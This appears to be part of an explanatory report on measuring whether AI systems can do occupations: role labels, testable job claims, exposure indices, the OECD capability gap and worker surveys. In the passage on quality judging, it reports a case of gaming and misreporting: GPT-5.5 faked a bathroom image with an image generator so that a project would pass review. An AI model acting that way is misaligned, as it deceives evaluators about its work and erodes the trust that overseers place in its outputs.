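A role label can directly describe the outcome someone cares about. For example, a developer worried about losing control of AI research wants to know whether AI could carry on that research without people. The label "could substitute for all our researchers" describes that situation, which scores of 5 for reasoning and 4 for planning do not.

Role labels also don't depend on a theory of abilities. To predict research performance from an ability profile, testers must know which abilities research requires and how they combine, and the evidence on both is weak. To assign a role label, they can examine the work directly, which also reveals failures to combine abilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed because they could not check and correct their own work, particularly on projects such as architecture and games, where checking requires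 looking at the result and interacting with it.

A role can also be a useful standard for rare expertise. One of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concerns work that a well-resourced team could otherwise do only by recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The need for such a specialist is the main barrier to the harm, so it makes sense to ask whether a model could take their place.

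However, even "all our researchers" describes research labour rather than progress, so Anthropic's alternative threshold measures progress. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this. For instance, the extra experiments may have to wait for the same limited supply of chips.

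### Problems with role labels

The same job title can cover different work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the exact activities in a job depend on the size and organization of the workplace. A junior researcher at a start-up might design experiments, while one at a large laboratory might only run them. Dorsey and Oppler write that the requirements of an occupation also change between career levels, from entry to expert. The SOC has no standard definition of "entry-level", since it puts trainees in the same category as the people who train them.

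Roles also change as AI takes over tasks. Suppose a researcher's job in 2024 had ten tasks, and AI now does eight of them. The researcher keeps the other two and gains three new ones, such as checking the AI's results. The AI can do 80% of the tasks in the 2024 job but none of those in the present job, because the researcher now does only what the AI cannot. A threshold of "all a researcher's tasks" could keep rising for as long as people found new things to do.

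The solution is to fix a date for the comparison. OpenAI's threshold refers to researchers as they worked in 2024, and Anthropic's comparison with rare weapons specialists assumes a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. But a fixed date becomes harder to use over time, as fewer people remember how long the work took without AI.

A role also combines abilities that an AI may have to very different degrees. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest at layout and visual design, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Saying only that neither model was "entry-level" would hide this difference, which would matter to a firm that already had a good designer and so would want GPT-5.

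AI may not gain abilities in the order that people do over a career. OpenAI's unit distance result came while the company's agents still failed at many routine research tasks, so an AI can do some of a senior scientist's work before it can do all of an intern's. People assume that anyone who can do the senior job can also do the junior one, because senior researchers have usually done junior work first.

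### How to make a role label testable

A claim that an AI can do a job becomes testable when its author specifies the tasks, the conditions, the required quality, the human help allowed and the cost.

The list of tasks should state how often each one occurs and the date the list applies to. If the claim is that an AI can do all of them, each task needs its own trials, because an AI can have a good average score even if it always fails one task. To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, testers need 59 successes in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). For the billing clerk's 28 tasks, that is 1,652 trials, more than the number of tasks in GDPval for all 44 occupations.

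Conditions include the information, software and time available. The Center for AI Safety specifies these fully, down to the type of graphics processor. An employer also needs to know whether the AI received a complete brief, since a colleague's ordinary request may leave out half of what the AI needs.

To assess quality, testers have to choose a standard and a judge. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so they asked for an overall judgement. Automated judges are cheaper than people but may pass too much work. The Center for AI Safety adjusted one to match human verdicts on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which a judge could discover only by opening the three-dimensional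 model. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one meets a professional standard.

How much human help is permitted matters because an AI that often fails can still save time. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a procedure in which an expert checks the AI's work and does the task if the result is unsatisfactory. Suppose that a task takes an expert 120 minutes and checking takes 20. If the AI succeeds half the time, the expert spends 20 + 0.5 × 120 = 80 minutes on average, which saves a third of the time. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the average is 128 minutes, which is slower than working without the AI. The AI saves time only if it succeeds more than one time in six. "Useful to an expert" is therefore a much lower standard than "can do the job alone", and test designers should state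 which standard they are using.

Cost should include this checking as well as running the AI. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, although half of the projects had cost $200 or less when people did them. An AI could therefore pass the test on a $100 project while costing more than a person. Anthropic's factor of five is looser than a normal employer's limit, but a developer in a hurry might pay more for researchers who work around the clock.

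For a billing clerk, a testable claim might look like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | All 28 tasks on O*NET's list in August 2026, with 59 trials of each |
| Conditions | Real orders and records from 20 firms, each firm's usual software, and requests in the staff's own words |
| Quality | Experienced billing supervisors, who don't know who did the work, would accept it without changes |
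| Help | A person may answer questions for up to 15 minutes a day |
| Cost | No more than a clerk's wages for the same work, including the time spent on questions and corrections |

A language model without a robot would fail this test because it could not clear jammed equipment. The author could remove the physical tasks, but could then claim only that the AI can do a billing clerk's digital tasks. The firm could separately test the AI's judgement about waiving fees by giving it a spending limit and reviewing its decisions.

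Anthropic's current research threshold specifies the staff and the cost, but not the individual tasks or the standard of work. The company writes that it cannot yet give highly specific details of the evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It could start by recording what its researchers do in one month and having outside experts compare the researchers' work with a model's attempts at the same tasks.

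## How can ability profiles be linked to occupations?

A table of requirements can link a classification of abilities to a classification of occupations without changing either. Each row is an occupation or a task, each column is an ability, and each cell records what the work needs. To estimate whether an AI system suits a job, one compares the system's ability profile with the job's row. Each new model needs its own profile, but the table only has to be updated when the work changes. Prunty and colleagues add that workers are poor judges of what an unfamiliar AI system can do, but good judges of what their own work requires.

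Each cell in the table can hold either an ability's importance, which is how much it matters to the work compared with other abilities, or its required level, which is how much of it the worker must have. Speaking may be equally important to a tour guide and a trial lawyer, but the lawyer needs a higher level of it. Economists use such tables to estimate occupational exposure, meaning how far AI could perform or assist with an occupation's work, and their results depend heavily on which quantity they choose.

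### Exposure through abilities

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published one of the best-known measures in 2021. They scored individual AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, on how closely they relate to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. An ability's exposure is the sum of its scores. An occupation's exposure is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by the importance and level O*NET gives each one.

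Suppose written comprehension has an exposure of 0.9 and finger dexterity has an exposure of 0.1. If their weights in a clerk's job are 4 and 1, the job's exposure is (4 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.74. If the weights are reversed for a watch repairer's job, its exposure is 0.26.

*Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, an OECD study that extended the measure to 23 countries, describes it as the degree to which occupations rely on the abilities in which AI has progressed most. It does not show whether AI has reached the level an occupation needs. Because the required level is part of the weight, a job that demands more written comprehension scores as more exposed, even though it is harder for AI to do.

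### Exposure through tasks

*GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 OpenAI-led paper by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, rates tasks directly instead of abilities. It counts a task as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time a worker needs to do it, without lowering the quality. Human judges and a language model applied this rule to O*NET's descriptions of work. The paper estimates that 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and that 19% have at least half exposed.

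The rule separates tasks that a language model alone would speed up from tasks that also need additional software. The main measure in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), the "beta" score, counts the second kind at half weight. If a model alone would speed up 10 of a billing clerk's 28 tasks, and 8 more would need extra software, the score is (10 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ 28 = 50%. It would be 36% without the software tasks and 64% if they counted fully.

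Tasks also need their own weights. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes three ways to weight them: by whether a task is core or supplemental to the occupation, by how long Claude estimates it takes, and by how often workers report doing it. The paper also cites a systematic review in which different exposure methods often led to contradictory conclusions.

### Limits of the task ratings

The 2023 scores became a standard input for research on AI and jobs. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that later studies often apply these scores to times, places and kinds of questions they were not designed for.

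The scores describe a model from early 2023. Lund and colleagues estimate that the best models have since gained 26% on Epoch AI's capability index, although a percentage means little on an index with an arbitrary zero point. If the tasks are rated again, the new scores depend on which model rates them. A team led by Yin had three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, apply the same rules, and their average exposure ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for occupations that mix mental and physical work. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) proposes requiring raters to base each score on outside evidence that others can inspect, and to recheck the score periodically.

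The ratings also describe American jobs. A Danish study left out occupations with no clear match in the US classification, and O*NET has no separate category for the data workers who help build AI systems. Even an occupation with the same name can involve different tasks in other countries. Largely for this reason, *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) estimates that workers in low-income countries are about 0.8 US standard deviations less exposed to AI than those in high-income countries.

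Eloundou et al. wrote that their analysis would be largely invalid if occupations cannot be broken down into tasks. In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) used language models to split 1,961 O*NET work activities into 15,817 small steps. A plumber's visit, for example, includes taking the request, reassuring the customer, finding the leak, cutting the pipe and collecting payment. A language model can handle the messages and the invoice but not the physical work, so a single score for "plumber" averages steps it can do with steps it cannot.

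Gao and Huang also found that physical work with tools was at the most exposed end in a well-known 2013 study of computerization, and planning and design at the least exposed, but that measures from the era of language models reverse this order. The reversal partly reflects what each generation of researchers counted as automation. An exposure ranking depends on the technology of its period as much as on the occupations themselves.

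The scores may not even measure exposure to AI. Rai, in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that the Felten index and the Eloundou scores mostly measure how much mental work an occupation involves. If so, they lack discriminant validity, and a decline in high-scoring jobs could be caused by anything that affects office work in general.

### Experts rate 13 tasks

Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes two small studies in which the OECD rated tasks first directly and then through abilities. In July 2022, twelve computer scientists stated how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that AI could carry out each of 13 tasks from German and US tests that certify workers in six occupations.

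Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92%. At least seven of the 12 experts agreed on nine tasks. They thought AI could do four of these and could not yet fully do the other five. No such majority agreed on the remaining four tasks. Some experts were more optimistic overall than others, with personal averages from 30% to 73%.

The wording of the tasks may also have affected the ratings. Most tasks with short descriptions received higher ratings than those with long ones. A manicure, described briefly, got 35%, while chemically waving hair, described at length, got 19%. The manicure may really be easier, since it is less risky than using chemicals near a person's head. But another short description was of making a 3D computer model, with no indication of whether the object was a cup or a car, so the experts had to guess how hard the task was.

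In September 2022 the experts rated the same tasks again, this time ability by ability. The OECD took 18 capabilities from a list by the consulting firm McKinsey and selected the few most relevant to each task. The experts chose one of three performance levels for each one, or marked it as unnecessary for people, for AI or for both. The OECD hoped this would help them focus on the general features of the technology rather than on unfamiliar workplaces.

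The experts liked the aim but struggled with the scales, finding the capabilities unclear and inconsistently structured and the human-level standard ambiguous. Linking tasks to abilities therefore still required judgement, but the difficulty shifted from describing the tasks to defining the abilities.

Expert ratings also go out of date. In mid-2022, the group considered it only moderately feasible for AI to write concisely and in a way that suits the reader, but ChatGPT was released that November.

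### The OECD's capability gap

In May 2026 the OECD published *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which uses its own nine five-level scales in place of McKinsey's list. The measure compares the level an occupation requires on each scale with the level AI has reached, and combines the differences into an AI Capability Gap index, where a low gap means high exposure. The OECD's earlier *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* outlined how to find the required levels. Job experts would judge a representative sample of occupations and tasks, and AI and statistical methods would extend their judgements to the rest of O*NET.

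As a tentative example, the same document uses the teacher's task of adapting lessons to students' needs. The table compares the task's requirements with the OECD's ratings of AI from November 2024.

| Scale | Required level | AI's level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The published index covers about 900 occupations. The figures below come from Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* and Il Foglio's *In Italia c’è tanta paura per le conseguenze dell’AI ma poco utilizzo* (2026).

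| Occupational group | Total gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Arts, sport and media | 4.2 |
| Management | 5.5 |
| Health professionals | 5.7 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks have a gap at or near zero. If AI gained one more level in the cognitive abilities, high exposure would spread to computing, business and finance, and to parts of management and the life sciences. Some of that advance may already have happened, because the OECD's last published ratings of AI are two years old.

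A gap of zero does not necessarily mean that a single AI system has all the abilities an occupation requires, because the OECD's ratings of AI combine different systems. The language level may come from one system and the manipulation level from a robot that cannot read documents.

The total also doesn't show which abilities AI lacks. A gap of 3 could mean that AI is one level short on three scales or three levels short on one. A modest general advance would close the first gap, but the second might require a breakthrough in an ability such as handling objects. Adding the gaps also assumes that levels are equivalent across scales, for which the OECD has no evidence. The nine separate gaps are more useful than their sum, and they show whether language models or robots are more relevant to an occupation.

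The gap index and older measures can give opposite ratings of the same job's exposure to AI. According to CIOtrends' *AI přepisuje požadavky na dovednosti. Nabídka odborníků zatím nestíhá*, another OECD report lists managers and chief executives among the most exposed workers, because AI has advanced most in the kind of non-routine mental work they do. On the gap index, chief executives are among the least exposed. Both results can be right, because the first reflects the kind of ability executives use and the second reflects the level they need. Executives rely heavily on reasoning, but they need more of it than AI has.

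### A survey of 410 employees

Prunty and colleagues, whose estimates of AI systems' abilities appeared earlier, built the other half of their method from a survey of workers. They received 539 responses and kept 410 after checking quality. The respondents worked in six domains:

- warehouses and logistics
- manufacturing, maintenance and repair
- numerical work, data and programming
- administration and planning
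- customer service, marketing and human resources
- hospitality, sales and client care

Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included checking, researching and building rapport. They then learned about the 18 abilities from definitions and examples, and took a quiz on them. For each chosen activity, they designed an imaginary robot helper by picking the five abilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them. Abilities they did not pick counted as zero.

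The answers were similar across jobs. For nearly every activity, workers gave the most points to planning, factual memory, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to carry out practised actions). Domains differed mostly in secondary abilities. For example, warehouse workers gave more points than average to spatial reasoning, and hospitality workers gave more to understanding what others think and feel. Correlations between the tables for any two domains ranged from 0.53 to 0.77. Workers recruited through companies and those recruited online also gave similar answers, so the pattern does not seem to depend on how respondents were recruited.

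Part of this shared core results from the design, because the list of abilities leaves out the specialist knowledge that separates a programmer from a nurse. The survey also relied on people's awareness of their own thinking. Few respondents picked object permanence, even though a warehouse worker needs it to remember boxes that are out of sight.

Prunty and colleagues scored a system's suitability for an activity by averaging its ability scores, weighted by the survey's points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second. The order changed mainly among the four weaker systems, where GPT-4o-mini ranked first among them for building rapport because of its strength in language and social cognition. For these six systems, the detailed table of requirements therefore added little to an overall ranking, but it could matter more for systems with more varied strengths.

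The method can help to choose activities as well as systems. Multiplying each activity's suitability by its importance ranked researching, administration and data analysis highest for trying out AI. At one company with 35 respondents, communicating and researching looked most promising, while problem solving and computer use were important but less suitable.

The survey measured how important each ability is, not what level is required, so these scores are not chances of success. A worker may give language 40 points for both greeting visitors and negotiating a contract, although negotiating requires far more language ability. The table also describes how people do the work. Programmers reported relying on planning and procedural memory, but an AI system may write code by recognizing patterns and rely less on both.

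### Three ways to combine abilities

A profile has several numbers, but deciding whether to use a system often requires a single one. Suppose a job depends on three abilities with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One system has levels of 4, 4 and 4, so its weighted average and weighted geometric mean are both 4. Another has levels of 6, 4 and 1, so its weighted average is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.4, and its weighted geometric mean is 6^0.5 × 4^0.3 × 1^0.2 ≈ 3.7.

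| Rule | Even system (4, 4, 4) | Uneven system (6, 4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 4 | 4.4 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 4 | 3.7 |
| Minimum | 4 | 1 |

The average prefers the uneven system, while the geometric mean slightly prefers the even one and the minimum strongly prefers it. All three are cases of one formula, the weighted power mean:

S = (Σ *w* × *a*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *a* is the level of an ability and *w* is its weight. The formula gives the average when *p* is 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* approaches minus infinity. In this example the systems tie when *p* is about 0.36. The weights and profiles don't determine *p*, so whoever uses the scores has to choose it.

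The result also depends on the scale used. Prunty and colleagues use the geometric mean, but they report each ability as a logarithm, *c*, so their rule is equivalent to taking the ordinary average of the *c* values. If 6, 4 and 1 were values of *c*, the uneven system would score 4.4 and rank higher. On a scale whose levels show only an order, such as the OECD's, neither mean is well justified.

The choice of *p* made little difference for the six systems Prunty and colleagues profiled. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 of the 18 activities across the whole range of *p* they tried. The choice matters most when systems have clearly different strengths, as in the example.

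Required levels would show which system qualifies in some cases where weights cannot. Only the uneven system qualifies for a job that needs levels of 5, 4 and 1, and only the even system qualifies for one that needs 3, 3 and 3, although the three weights could be the same in both jobs.

The best rule also depends on whether the work can be divided. If the third ability is speaking to customers and a colleague can take all the calls, the uneven system's weakness hardly matters and the average is a reasonable guide, but the minimum is more accurate if the same worker has to handle each case from start to finish.

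### What a table of requirements leaves out

A list of tasks does not show the order in which people do them. According to Lund and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Demirer and co-authors models production as a sequence of steps in which AI takes over runs of consecutive steps and firms combine the remaining steps into new jobs. Suppose billing has five steps and AI can do three of them. If AI does the first three, there is one handover between AI and a person, but if it does the first, third and fifth, there are four. At ten minutes per handover, the second arrangement takes half an hour longer per case, even though AI does 60% of the steps in both.

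The OECD finds the largest gaps in work that involves judgement and responsibility, but none of its nine scales measures responsibility or authority. A system at level 5 on all nine would still lack a judge's authority to sentence people.

The table also describes jobs as they are now, but firms can redesign them. The OECD proposes discussing redesign separately with people from each occupation. They would consider whether society wants AI to do a task, whether suitable systems exist or are in development, and how people would need to adjust to working with them. On the first question, Lund and colleagues describe an audit of 844 tasks by 1,500 workers, which identified a "red light" group that workers did not want automated even where AI could do them.

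Automating the same number of tasks can have different effects, depending on which tasks are automated. In a study of job advertisements in 39 countries, Klein Teeselink and Carey separated automation that raises the expertise a job needs from automation that lowers it. Only automation that lowers the expertise needed predicted stagnant wages and job losses. For example, a billing clerk's job may need more skill if AI takes over the simple invoices and leaves the difficult disputes, but less experienced people could do the job if AI takes over the disputes instead.

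### Do exposure scores predict use or employment?

Exposure scores are moderately good at predicting in which occupations people use AI most. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage*, found that the scores rank occupations in broadly the same order as data on Claude use. The most exposed tenth of occupations accounted for about 45% of use. But people in computing used Claude more than their exposure would suggest, and office and administrative workers used it less.

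These data come from one company's users, so they cannot show adoption in the whole economy. Surveys suggest a similar gap between what AI could do and what people do with it. An OECD survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries found that fewer than 10% use generative AI for work every day, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026). In Italy, Il Foglio applied the OECD's method to office occupations and counted about 1.8 million exposed workers, but only 16.4% of Italian firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. Low use may only mean that firms have not yet bought the software or reorganized the work, so it does not show that an exposure score is wrong.

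The evidence on employment is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* found no clear overall relationship between the Felten measure and employment growth, but among occupations with high computer use, employment grew faster in those with greater exposure. Later studies found worse outcomes for exposed workers. Klein Teeselink and Carey report a 6.1% fall in job advertisements for highly exposed occupations. Dominski and Lee, who updated their scores as AI improved, compared US data from around the start of 2023 with data from two years later. They found that a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points.

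That is a very large effect for a technology that few people used daily at work, so other causes probably contributed. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns that most studies linking exposure to employment cannot separate AI from other influences on the economy. If Rai is right that the scores mostly measure mental work, separating them is even harder, because the scores will also pick up a fall in office hiring that has nothing to do with AI.

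Combining scores improves predictions of unemployment risk. Lund and colleagues report that Frank and co-authors found the scores to be weakly and sometimes negatively correlated, and that no single score predicted this risk well. An ensemble of established measures explained 29.8% of the variation in risk between occupations. Adding the ensemble to data on education, skills and region raised the explained share by 18 percentage points to 75.5%. These results support using several measures together, but they do not show which, if any, captures the effect of AI.

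Workers whose occupations face a high risk of change do not necessarily face a high risk of hardship. Manning and co-authors found that workers in exposed occupations tend to have more savings and more transferable skills than others, and many could therefore adapt. Workers with high exposure but few savings or transferable skills need the most help.

The International Labour Organization advises against using exposure scores to forecast job losses. In a research brief quoted in Daily Tribune's *ILO flags limits of AI job exposure data* (2026), it describes them as "early warning indicators" of where tasks are likely to change. A labour ministry could likewise use the OECD's gaps to decide which occupations to examine first. It would then need surveys of firms, wages and hiring to find out whether billing clerks were losing their jobs, doing different work or sending more invoices.
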